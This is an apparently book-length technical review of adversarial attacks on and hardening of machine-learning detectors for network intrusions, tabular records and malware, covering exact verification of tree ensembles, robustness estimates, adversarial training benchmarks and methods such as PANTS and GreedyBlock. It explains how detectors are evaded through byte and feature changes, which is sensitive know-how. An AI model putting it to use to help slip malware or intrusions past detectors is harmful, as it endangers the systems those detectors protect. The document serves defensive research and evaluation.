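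A real ensemble has far too many regions to list. Zaro's XGBoost detector, with 300 trees of up to 256 leaves, has up to 256^300 combinations of leaves, although most contradict one another. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints while some variables must be whole numbers. For the two trees, it is:

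$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\ & b \\
\text{subject to}\ & p_1 \le p_2 \\
& l_1 = p_1, \quad l_2 = 1 - p_1 \\
& l_3 + l_4 = p_2, \quad l_5 = 1 - p_2, \quad l_3 \le p_3 \le 1 - l_4 \\
& 2l_1 - l_2 + 2l_3 - l_4 - l_5 \le 0 \\
& b \ge 12.5 - 5p_1 - 7.5p_2, \quad b \ge 4 - 4p_3
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable p_1 is 1 if the mean is below 420, p_2 is 1 if the mean is below 450, and p_3 is 1 if the rate is below 5.2. Otherwise, each is 0. The first constraint holds because a mean below 420 is also below 450. Each l lies between 0 and 1 and marks whether the flow reaches a particular leaf. The next two lines select one leaf per tree in agreement with the tests. The fourth constraint requires a benign score, and the last line makes b at least as large as the percentage change in each feature. The solution is p_1 = 0, p_2 = 1, p_3 = 0 and b = 5.

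A solver that finishes returns this change with a proof that no smaller one works, while a heuristic search returns a change without that proof. Kantchelian and colleagues also describe a faster search that repeatedly alters whichever feature helps most. In this example, it would raise the mean to 450 and stop. They designed the search to alter as few features as possible, and this is the best answer for that aim, but its percentage change is two and a half times the smallest that works.

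The program can include other linear rules, such as the rule that exactly one entry of a one-hot feature is 1. Some rules of flow records are harder to include. For example, the total number of bytes is the mean packet size times the packet count, which is linear only if the mean or the count is fixed.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, partly because pixels can vary independently. Their boosted trees and random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, yet they were the easiest of the seven models to evade under every distance. The researchers then hardened the boosted trees against changes to a few pixels. The solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so they reported the best evasions it had found within an hour. Under the other three distances, these evasions were smaller than the exact minimum for the original trees. Hardening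 therefore made the model weaker under those distances, because the true minimum can be no larger than the best evasion found. The improvement against changes to a few pixels is less certain, because a longer search might have found smaller evasions.

The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) saves time by finding a lower bound on the smallest evading change instead of its exact size. In the two-tree example, a change of 4.5% cannot raise the mean above 418 bytes, so tree 1 still outputs +2. Tree 2 outputs at least −1, so the score stays at 1 or more and no change of that size evades the detector.

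Adding up each tree's worst leaf in this way can underestimate robustness, because one flow may not reach all of those leaves. Chen and colleagues treat each leaf as a box in feature space and check which boxes overlap, first within small groups of trees and then within larger ones. Stopping early still gives a valid guarantee. On a hardened ensemble of 200 trees, they verified 78% of digit images against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the mixed-integer program.

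### From a gradient to a byte

Byte-level classifiers have gradients, but not with respect to the bytes. MalConv represents each byte by an embedding of eight numbers, and the gradient shows how the score responds to small changes in those numbers. Only 256 points in the embedding space correspond to bytes, so a gradient step almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any byte and can't be written to a file.

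A gradient attack therefore has to choose an actual byte that approximates the step. It may take the byte whose embedding is nearest to the end of the step, or it may use the gradient to predict how much each possible replacement would change the score:

$$\Delta_{b \to b'} \approx g^{\top}\left(e(b') - e(b)\right)$$

Here g is the gradient at the current byte b, e gives a byte's embedding, and b' is the replacement. The prediction assumes the score changes linearly between the two embeddings. This is accurate for very small changes, but even the nearest other byte may be far enough away that the slope has changed direction. Choosing the byte nearest to the end of a gradient step can also fail, because after a short step that byte may be the original one.

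The predictions for different positions also interfere with one another. Each assumes that all other bytes stay the same, but a typical attack changes many at once, and MalConv's filters read 500 bytes together. Because of max-pooling, only windows that supply one of the 128 surviving maxima receive any gradient. About 97% of the windows in a 2 MB file therefore receive none, even though new content in one of them could produce a new maximum.

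These errors cause the attack to miss evasive files, which makes the detector look more robust than it is. They don't produce false successes as long as the evaluator scores the real file after choosing the bytes. A search that scores actual byte changes avoids the approximation, but it has to run the model many more times.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

A successful attack on an input gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change below that size does. Over a whole test set, true robust accuracy is at most the accuracy that remains under attack and at least the share of inputs that a certificate covers. These bounds hold only for the changes that the threat model allows.

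An estimate provides neither bound. The best-known estimate is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts from a genuine lower bound:

$$\beta_L = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

The numerator is the lead of the predicted class c over another class j, and L_j is the steepest slope of that lead anywhere near the input. If the lead is 2 and the slope never exceeds 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the prediction. Finding the steepest slope of a large network is impractical, so Weng and colleagues measure slopes in 500 batches of 1,024 random points, record the steepest in each batch, and use extreme value theory to extrapolate to the maximum. If the samples miss a small region with a slope of 20, a change of 0.1 might be enough to alter the prediction, even though the score is still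 0.5.

When Weng and colleagues tested the score on Inception-v3, an image classifier, it exceeded the size of a successful attack for up to 25% of images, which a true lower bound can never do. They note that the differences were fairly small. On two other networks, the score was too large for at most 4% of images.

CLEVER fails on Goodfellow's staircase, as PGD does, because every slope it samples is zero, which makes the model appear perfectly robust. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp would satisfy CLEVER's requirement that the function have no jumps, but random samples would still almost always miss the ramps. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) handles gradient masking by using a smooth approximation of the layer that causes it when computing gradients. This requires knowing which layer that is, and it doesn't help with a tree ensemble, which has no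 smooth model underneath the steps.

Some scores in the intrusion detection literature share only a name with the established robustness metric. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports CLEVER scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance attacks and above 8 for brute-force attacks, but each score is the average distance between 100 flows of the same class. The calculation doesn't use the classifier, so the score would be the same however robust the detector was.

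In tests by Raj and colleagues, the single-step gradient attack, at a budget of 0.01 on standardised features, left their convolutional network with 95.5% accuracy. The same altered flows reduced a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, so they recommend convolutional networks. But they acknowledge that such attacks produce broken packets, so the results do not show how either model would handle valid traffic. Their features also include flow identifiers and timestamps, the kind of label-leaking columns that Zaro removed. The forest may have relied on these columns, in which case we could infer little from its drop in accuracy about forests trained without them.

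## Does adversarial training protect classifiers of tabular records?

Adversarial training runs an attack against a model while the model is still learning. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training records. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used for images, adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst altered version of each record:

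$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for record x after the change δ, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation simulates the attacker by searching the allowed changes Δ(x) for the one that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered records. In practice, each training step attacks a small batch of records and updates θ using the altered versions.

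For images, Δ(x) is a ball around x, but for a flow record it should contain only valid changes, which alter features the attacker controls and produce a possible row. If the search could raise only the mean of the ten-packet flow, the model would learn to resist a row that no traffic can produce, so the padded flow is a more useful training example.

The inner search is also approximate. If it misses the most damaging valid change, the model never trains against that change. A weak attack therefore produces a weak defence, in addition to making robustness tests misleading.

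### Results on five datasets

For their benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues trained five neural networks on each of five datasets, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with CAA, which combines gradient steps with a genetic search. Four of the datasets contain phishing, botnet, loan and intensive-care data. The fifth contains 17,584 Windows programs, described by features such as imported functions and byte frequencies. The benchmark covers more than 200 models, including versions that also trained on synthetic data.

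The table gives robust accuracy in percent, without adversarial training and then with it. None of these models trained on synthetic data.

| Network | Phishing URLs | Botnet traffic | Loans | Intensive care | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 94 → 95 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 94 → 96 |
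| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 95 → 92 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 | 93 → 93 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 97 → 99 |

STG's starting value of 63.8% on the intensive-care data comes from the detailed results. The summary table gives 50.3%, which is also VIME's value and may be a copying error.

Adversarial training made every network more robust on the phishing URLs, and several much more robust on other datasets. But Simonetto and colleagues' results include clear exceptions to their claim that it improves robustness in all cases. STG's robust accuracy on the loan data fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, and TabNet's accuracy on botnet traffic fell from 96.0% to 0.2% even without an attack.

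The attack never lowered the accuracy of the undefended malware networks by more than two percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues call these networks completely robust and left the dataset out of their later experiments. But the attack may have missed valid changes that exist, because so many features are linked, as its shorter searches did against RLN on the botnet data.

### Robust accuracy and false alarms

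Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing URLs, and measure all of these accuracies on that class alone, with or without an attack. The figures are therefore detection rates, and a model can reach 100% by flagging everything.

TabNet comes close to doing this on the phishing URLs. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on unaltered URLs from 93.4% to 99.5%, and its robust accuracy of 91.8% is the highest of the five networks. But the appendix gives it a precision of 62.6%, which means that more than a third of the URLs it flags are legitimate. Because half of the URLs in the dataset are phishing, the false positive rate follows from the precision and the detection rate, and it comes to 59%. The same calculation for all five networks gives these results, in percent:

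| Network | Robust accuracy | Legitimate URLs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 6 → 8 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 6 → 9 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 7 → 8 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 9 → 22 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5 → 59 |

Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of TabTransformer, RLN and VIME by between 20 and 48 points, and their false positive rates by a few points. STG's false positive rate more than doubled, so part of its 32-point gain in robust accuracy may come from flagging more URLs. Even the lowest of these false positive rates is far above the 0.1% to 1% that Anderson and Roth allowed their malware detectors.

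Accuracy on each class also explains the collapses. The adversarially trained TabNet labels nearly all botnet traffic benign, yet its overall accuracy is 99.3% because 99.3% of the records are benign. On the loan data, STG's overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 78.8% even though it stopped recognising most bad loans, because about 80% of borrowers repay. On the intensive-care data, TabNet makes the opposite error and predicts death for nearly every patient, which gives it a detection rate of 98.4% but an overall accuracy of 10.4%.

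Some of the collapsed models still rank records well. TabNet's area under the ROC curve on the botnet data fell only from 0.996 to 0.978. Adversarial training seems to have shifted TabNet's scores relative to the decision threshold more than it damaged the ranking, so a new threshold might restore much of the lost detection. Simonetto and colleagues did not compare the models at a fixed false positive rate, which would have separated real gains in robustness from score shifts.

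A few gains are convincing even without that comparison. RLN went from catching none of the altered bad loans to catching 63.0%, while the share of good loans it flagged rose only from 37% to 39%. VIME's robust accuracy on botnet traffic rose from 40.8% to 94.0%, while its precision stayed at 99.7%.

### Adding synthetic records

Data augmentation adds artificial records to the training data. Simonetto and colleagues used five generators to make 100 synthetic rows for every real row. A generator is a model that learns the distribution of the real rows and produces new ones. They also adapted Cutmix, a technique from image recognition, which combines a random half of the features of one row with the remaining features of another row of the same class. Each training batch held as many synthetic rows as real ones, and adversarial training altered half of the synthetic rows and half of the real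 ones.

Without adversarial training, the effect of augmentation on robustness is hard to predict. VIME catches about 95% of unaltered botnet traffic with or without synthetic rows, but its robust accuracy is 40.8% without them, 22.9% with rows generated by WGAN and 67.0% with rows generated by TableGAN.

Simonetto and colleagues also report that augmentation alone can outperform adversarial training alone, citing the generators GOGGLE and CTGAN on phishing URLs. Their detailed results for those two generators show this only for TabNet trained with CTGAN, which reaches 94.8%, compared with 91.8% for adversarial training alone. Both versions of TabNet flag about 60% of legitimate URLs, so neither is a usable detector.

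Augmentation is more useful when combined with adversarial training. In 16 of 20 pairings of a network with a dataset, at least one kind of synthetic data gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training alone. These figures are also detection rates, but some of them rose without an increase in false alarms. With Cutmix, VIME's robust accuracy on the loans rose from 10.4% to 52.9%, while the share of good loans it flagged fell from 35% to 29%.

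Cutmix was the best choice in seven of the 20 pairings, more than any generator. This is surprising because a row assembled from two others can easily break the relations between features.

Some combinations of adversarial training and synthetic data made the classifier useless, and Simonetto and colleagues could not find out why. They compared synthetic loan records generated by WGAN, which had led to a collapse, with records from TableGAN, which they considered unproblematic. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did no better than chance, so a defender could not have foreseen the collapse by inspecting the synthetic records.

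### Why attacks that ignore constraints rank models wrongly

Simonetto and colleagues also attacked the networks without regard to the relations between features. Many of the networks looked more robust under this attack, even though it has more freedom to alter rows, because the evaluation discards any altered row that breaks a constraint, even if it fools the model, and counts the original row as correctly classified.

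This attack barely changed any network's accuracy on the loan data. Tested only with this attack, the undefended RLN would have appeared fully robust, although valid attacks reduce its accuracy to zero.

The order of the undefended networks on phishing URLs changes as well:

| Network | Attack that ignores constraints | Attack that respects constraints |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 82.5 | 8.9 |
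| STG | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| VIME | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| TabNet | 29.9 | 11.0 |

A defender who relied on the unconstrained attack to compare the models would choose RLN over STG, even though STG is far more robust against valid attacks.

After adversarial training, scores on the phishing URLs differ by at most three points between the unconstrained and constrained attacks. On the loan data, however, the adversarially trained VIME scores 65.5% under the unconstrained attack and 10.4% under the constrained one.

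### Training on traffic that could exist

A row can satisfy every written constraint even if no real sequence of packets could produce it. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, address this by searching for packet sequences instead of rows. Their system, PANTS, combines an ordinary attack with an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas.

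The formulas describe how the classifier computes its features, what the attacker can change, which sequences the network protocols allow, and what must remain true for the traffic to serve its purpose. In Jin and Apostolaki's example, delaying an internet call's packets until they resemble web browsing might fool the classifier, but it would make the call unusable.

PANTS first uses the attack to propose changes to features or packets that push the classifier away from the correct answer. The attack can be PGD or a method that needs no gradient, so PANTS also works on random forests. The solver then looks for a possible packet sequence close to the proposal. If the proposal conflicts with the rules, PANTS removes some of the proposed changes and adds others back, giving priority to those that do most to cause misclassification.

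For the ten-packet flow, the attack might target a mean packet size of 420 bytes and a total of 4,000 bytes, which no ten packets can satisfy together. If the mean affects the classifier more, PANTS can drop the target for the total, and the solver can return ten padded packets that total 4,200 bytes. The feature calculation doesn't have to be differentiable, because the solver handles it as a set of formulas.

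Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on three network classifiers, each built with several kinds of model. Its median success rate was 35.31%, 70% higher than that of Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning, and twice that of BAP, a gradient-based attack. Some classifiers were much easier to fool. In one task, an attacker who controlled the communicating computers succeeded on 81.12% of attempts against a simple neural network and 99.80% against a transformer. Such an attacker could be a developer, rather than an intruder, who makes an application's traffic look like a game's because the network gives games a faster route.

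To harden a classifier, PANTS repeatedly generates such samples and trains the classifier on them. According to Jin and Apostolaki, this improves robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy, and the improvement extends to attackers with abilities that the training did not cover. Standard adversarial training with PGD did reduce accuracy in their example. They call existing research classifiers 70.33% vulnerable to PANTS, so the 52.7% is presumably a fall in the share of attacks that succeed. The abstract does not specify whether this figure is a relative change or a difference in percentage points, and the figure cannot be compared with the gains that Simonetto and colleagues report on other data.

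Training on realistic synthetic traffic hardened classifiers much less than training on adversarial samples. NetShare, a generator of network traces, was 92% less effective than PANTS at hardening a random forest and 99% less effective at hardening a transformer, and it did not harden the simple neural network. Jin and Apostolaki point out that such a generator is designed to match the original distribution, whereas adversarial samples usually lie outside it. This may also explain why augmentation alone gave Simonetto and colleagues erratic results.

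PANTS depends on the rules that the operator writes. If those rules exclude something attackers can do, the classifier never trains against it.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, transformers trained on many synthetic tables so that they can classify rows of a new table without further training. The user supplies the row to classify and some labelled rows, called the context. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both models with CAA on three of the benchmark's datasets. They left out the botnet and malware data, which have too many features for these models.

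The table gives detection rates in percent, first without an attack and then under CAA. XGBoost, the random forest and STG are undefended models included for comparison.

| Model | Phishing URLs | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 96.7 → 20.2 | 59.6 → 10.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 97.4 → 16.3 | 67.9 → 10.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
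| Random forest | 95.9 → 48.3 | 64.6 → 27.5 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 93.3 → 56.9 | 66.0 → 52.6 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models are about as easy to evade as XGBoost and much easier than STG. Even these low figures may overstate the foundation models' robustness, since their robust accuracy on the phishing URLs more than halved when Djilani and colleagues extended the genetic search from 50 to 200 generations.

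The transfer attacks show a larger error in the random forest's measured robustness. The forest's detection rate was 27.5% under direct attack but only 6.5% on loans altered to fool VIME. Those loans came from the same attack under the same limits, so the forest's true robust accuracy is at most 6.5%.

An attacker can also use a foundation model as the substitute in a transfer attack instead of training one. On the intensive-care data, adversarial examples made against TabICL lowered XGBoost's detection rate from 80.4% to 56.7%.

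Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. One is ordinary adversarial training, which updates the model's weights. The other, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

$$\min_{\delta^*}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L\left(h(x+\delta \mid X+\delta^*,\, Y,\, \theta),\, y\right)\right]$$

X holds the context rows, Y holds their labels, and δ* is the change the defender makes to those rows. The procedure splits the context into parts, sets one part aside and attacks its rows while the model uses the remaining parts as context. It then replaces the original rows with the altered ones, keeps their correct labels, and repeats this for the next part. Later attacks therefore run against a context that already contains altered rows. After several passes, the model has labelled examples of disguised records. Every alteration starts from the clean row, so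 repeated passes don't push a row past the defender's budget of 0.3. The attacker's budget was 0.5.

This raised robust accuracy on the loans from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% and worked better than updating the weights. Djilani and colleagues note that the result still falls short of adversarially trained conventional networks, citing 81.5% for STG on the same data. The comparison should also include false positives. The closest match in the benchmark's detailed results, an STG trained with CTGAN rows, reached 81.2% but flagged 58% of the loans that borrowers repaid.

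### Regularising a network layer by layer

Other researchers keep the min-max objective and add penalties to the loss. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, propose a method called LARAR, which measures how far an attack shifts the internal activations of each layer:

$$\mathrm{LVS}^{(l)} = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert h^{(l)}(x^{adv}) - h^{(l)}(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^{(l)}(x)\rVert_2}$$

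Here h^(l)(x) is the output of layer l for the original record and h^(l)(x^adv) is its output for the altered one. LARAR multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds the results to the loss. It also adds a small classifier to each layer and penalises differences between original and altered records in their gradients and final hidden outputs.

On UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion detection dataset, LARAR's accuracy was 95.0% without an attack. Under PGD it fell to 33.2%, compared with 28.7% for an adversarially trained baseline without LARAR's layer scores and 8.9% for an undefended network. All three results under PGD are below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two classes.

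The attacks behind these figures were weak. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 inside a ball of radius 0.3, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point. The single-step gradient attack, which uses the whole budget at once, did more damage and left LARAR with 31.5%, though a well-tuned PGD should do at least as much damage as a single step. Nasir and colleagues leave tests against new adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, to future work.

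The tests were also too permissive. They applied no validity constraints, so the attacks could change every feature independently, including categories coded as numbers. Nasir and colleagues argue that the limit on each feature keeps the traffic meaningful, but it doesn't preserve the relations between features.

The method itself also has a flaw. The penalty for a layer is its weight times its score, and the score is never negative, so training can always lower the loss by lowering the weight, even below zero. Both weights started at 1 and ended near −19. With a negative weight, the loss falls when a layer shifts more under attack, which is the reverse of the penalty's purpose. The scores of both layers still fell during training, probably because other parts of the loss discourage such shifts. Nasir and colleagues credit the adaptive weights with the largest single improvement, but the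 negative final weights make that explanation doubtful.

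## Does adversarial training work for malware, and must its examples be real programs?

Adversarial training needs many altered inputs. A gradient attack on a table row can produce one in a fraction of a second, but an altered program must still run, so an attack on a program has to analyse its code before changing it. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues calculated how long this would take for one published attack on byte-level classifiers. The attack took 4,424 seconds per program on average, and one pass through their training data required 220,000 altered programs, which would have taken about 31 years to compute one after another.

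Earlier research avoided this effort by working with features. For example, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses binary feature vectors, in which each entry is 1 if the program has some property, such as importing a particular function, and 0 if it doesn't. Altering a vector takes almost no effort because nobody has to build the corresponding program. But a defender needs to know whether a detector trained on such vectors also withstands programs that attackers can build.

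### Training on programs that still run

Lucas and colleagues hardened MalConv against three attacks, all of which assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters:

- **In-place replacement (IPR)** rewrites machine instructions where they stand, for example by swapping an instruction for an equivalent one or reordering two that do not affect each other.
- **Displacement (Disp)** moves blocks of code to another part of the file, connects them with jumps, and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
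- **Kreuk**, which bears the name of its first author, appends bytes to the end of the file.

IPR and Disp consider one change at a time and keep it only if the gradient predicts it will raise the model's error. Disp and Kreuk have a budget that lets the file grow by 1%, 3% or 5%.

To speed up training, Lucas and colleagues capped IPR and Disp at one to ten passes over each program, down from 200 in the original attacks. They also fixed cases where the attack code ran very slowly, which cut the average time for five passes of IPR from 2,116 seconds to 132, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. An epoch (one run through the training data) then took one to ten days instead of several months.

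Training began with a MalConv network that already detected 96% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. Each batch contained four original programs and four altered ones, and every new attack ran against the latest version of the network. The test used 100 unseen malicious programs, and IPR and Disp now had up to 200 passes. An attack succeeded if it pushed the score below the network's own threshold, which was set to flag 0.1% of benign files. This prevented a network from looking robust by flagging everything, as some of the tabular models in Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark did.

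The table gives, in percent, the success rate of each attack after a full epoch of training and the share of unaltered malware the network still detected. The rows for Disp and IPR training are averages over networks trained with different numbers of passes.

| Training examples | Disp succeeds | IPR succeeds | Kreuk succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96 |
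| Disp | 14 | 15 | 65 | 95 |
| IPR | 81 | 10 | 83 | 95 |
| Kreuk, 1% budget | 66 | 16 | 30 | 90 |
| All three attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91 |

The best individual networks did better than these averages. Ten passes of Disp in training cut the success of Disp attacks from 90% to 5%, and ten passes of IPR cut the success of IPR attacks from 26% to 6%.

Protection also transferred between attacks, but unevenly. Training on Disp helped against Kreuk and vice versa, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to both attacks inserting contiguous blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the network. IPR can only rewrite existing bytes, and training on it gave almost no protection against Kreuk. Training on all three attacks gave broad protection but lowered detection by five points.

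That network was also tested against an attack tool called MAB-Malware, which makes changes that were not in its training data, such as renaming and adding sections. It classified 49% of the altered programs correctly, compared with 23% for the original network. Some of the tool's changes occasionally break the program.

All these results apply to a restricted set of files. The attacks work only on 32-bit programs that a disassembler can process, which excludes packed programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted. Lucas and colleagues also attacked only programs that the original network had classified with high confidence, so that any evasion would be due to the attack.

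### How much effort must the training attack make?

Augmenting the training data with random changes of the same kinds, made without using the network, takes the least computation but worked poorly. Random displacements reduced the success of Disp attacks from 90% to 78%, while displacements chosen with the gradient reduced it to 13%. Random appended bytes reduced the success of Kreuk attacks from 84% to 79%, while chosen bytes reduced it to 30%. Random IPR changes had no effect.

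Random changes did not save much time either. For Disp and Kreuk, choosing the changes took only 12 to 20% longer than making them at random. For IPR, the random version was slower, taking 478 seconds per program compared with 132.

Although the changes have to be chosen, they don't have to be chosen very well. Lucas and colleagues varied the number of Disp passes in training and tested each network against the full attack:

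| Disp passes in training | Seconds per example | Success of the full Disp attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% |

A single pass achieves most of the reduction from 90%. Similarly, networks trained only on files that had grown by 1% resisted attacks with a 5% budget about as well as networks trained on larger changes.

Training on examples with large changes can make a classifier worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk examples with all three budgets, detection of unaltered malware at the 0.1% false positive rate fell from 96% to 17%. A network that separates the classes this badly needs a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, and almost any malicious program can score below it. The success rate of Kreuk attacks rose to 94%.

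Disp training provides most of its robustness early, and further training mainly restores detection of unaltered malware. After 10,000 batches, it had reduced the success of Disp attacks to 21%, but the network detected only 90% of unaltered malware. Another 45,000 batches brought attack success down to 14% and detection back up to 95%.

### Giving up on working programs

Lucas and colleagues also trained the network on altered files that almost certainly won't run as programs. Their Greedy method ranks a file's bytes by their influence on the score and changes each of the top 1% to the value that most misleads the network. Training on these files still reduced the success rate of Disp attacks to 67%, IPR attacks to 22% and Kreuk attacks to 54%, but detection of unaltered malware fell to 86%.

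In 2024, Lucas, Lin and colleagues developed this idea into GreedyBlock in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. GreedyBlock places the misleading bytes in one to five contiguous blocks because Disp and Kreuk attacks place them that way. It finds where the score depends most on the bytes, fills those places with random values, and takes up to ten gradient steps. After each step, it replaces the result with the nearest actual bytes. It stops early if the file crosses the decision threshold.

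Training alters only one file per batch, rather than half the batch, so the network trains mostly on unaltered programs. It also uses dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and internal units, to discourage the network from relying on a few bytes.

The best GreedyBlock network outperformed the one trained on all three attacks. Against IPR, and Disp and Kreuk at three budgets each, the highest attack success rate was 17%, compared with 33% for the earlier network. The GreedyBlock network also detected 96% of unaltered malware, compared with 91%. Training it took 929,000 seconds of computation, while generating the examples for the earlier network would take about 15 million seconds.

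The "hours" in the title are about 258 hours, or nearly 11 days, and the "months" are about 173 days. The earlier project had already cut its waiting time to ten days or less per epoch by using 13 servers, while GreedyBlock runs on one, so the method mainly saves computation and hardware.

Training with GreedyBlock protects slightly less against specific attacks than training on those attacks directly. IPR succeeded against 10% of the files, compared with 7% for the most robust network trained on IPR alone. A more serious concern is that Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions with different settings, then used the same 100 malicious files both to choose the best one and to measure its robustness. Part of its lead may therefore be luck, and a test on new files would be more convincing. The 258 hours also leave out the search, which took several months of attacks.

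To shorten such searches, they propose estimating a network's robustness from quick measurements, such as the size of its gradients and its resistance to the fast Kreuk attack. They fit a linear regression to some networks they have already attacked and use it to rank the others. Attacking only the top tenth of this ranking almost always found the most robust network. The version of the procedure that needed the least computation used 219 epochs of training instead of 375 and full attacks on 50 networks instead of 375. The estimates separate good networks from bad ones, but they don't rank the good ones reliably. Among the last 12 candidates, the correlation between estimated and measured robustness was only 0.06.

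GreedyBlock also did better than adversarial training on a second network, AvastNet, but the size of its advantage is unclear. The paper's text gives the best model's robustness as 71%, while a table gives 88%.

### Can unrealistic examples stop realistic attacks?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, hardened two models in each of three domains. They used examples from a realistic attack for one model, and for the other the same number of examples from an attack that takes less computation but can produce examples that could not exist in practice. They then tested both models against the realistic attack.

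The realistic attack on text replaces words with synonyms. The one on botnet traffic changes flow features while respecting the relations between them, and the one on Windows malware modifies the program file. The table gives the average time to generate one example and the conclusion about the unrealistic examples.

| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Do unrealistic examples protect? |
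|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | Partly |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | Yes |
| Windows malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | No |

Unrealistic examples therefore failed for malware, where they would have saved the most time. A realistic malware example took over 22,000 times as long to generate as an unrealistic one, compared with about eight times for botnet traffic. Generating more unrealistic examples did not make up for their lack of realism.

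To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an input. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks move the input in the same direction and 0 if they move it at right angles. If one attack changed only a program's import features and another changed only its byte histogram, the similarity would be 0. They also defined a measure of how far an attack goes, which they call aggressiveness:

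$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here x is the original input, x̂ is the altered one, and D is the Euclidean distance. The nearest neighbour, x^nn, is the closest original input that belongs to the attacker's target class and is classified correctly by the model. For malware, this is the closest benign program that the model classifies as benign. If that program is at a distance of 10 and the attack moves the malware by 4, the aggressiveness is 0.4. Dividing by the distance to the nearest neighbour makes it possible to compare domains whose distances have different scales.

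In the text and botnet experiments, the useful unrealistic attacks moved inputs about as far as the realistic ones did, and in similar directions. In the malware experiment, the unrealistic attacks moved programs a much shorter distance than the realistic ones did, and in different directions. This difference plausibly explains the results, because training on altered inputs changes the model mainly around those inputs. Training hardly changes the decision boundary in other directions, so attacks that move inputs that way can still succeed, however many examples the defender adds elsewhere.

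### Android malware: the model and the features matter

Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that such results depend on choices that most studies never vary. Most of the 20 earlier studies they list hardened only one type of classifier. The list includes studies led by Al-Dujaili, Dyrmishi and Lucas. They also object that Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test their models against attackers who had full knowledge of the models.

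Their own framework, Rubik, varies several choices at once. They applied it to two Android datasets, with about 150,000 and 323,000 apps, and trained three types of model: a linear classifier, a decision tree and a deep neural network. Each model read one of two feature sets. DREBIN is sparse, with 10,000 binary features selected from 1.5 million, and RAMDA is dense, with 379 features. Training more than 1,000 models took over six months.

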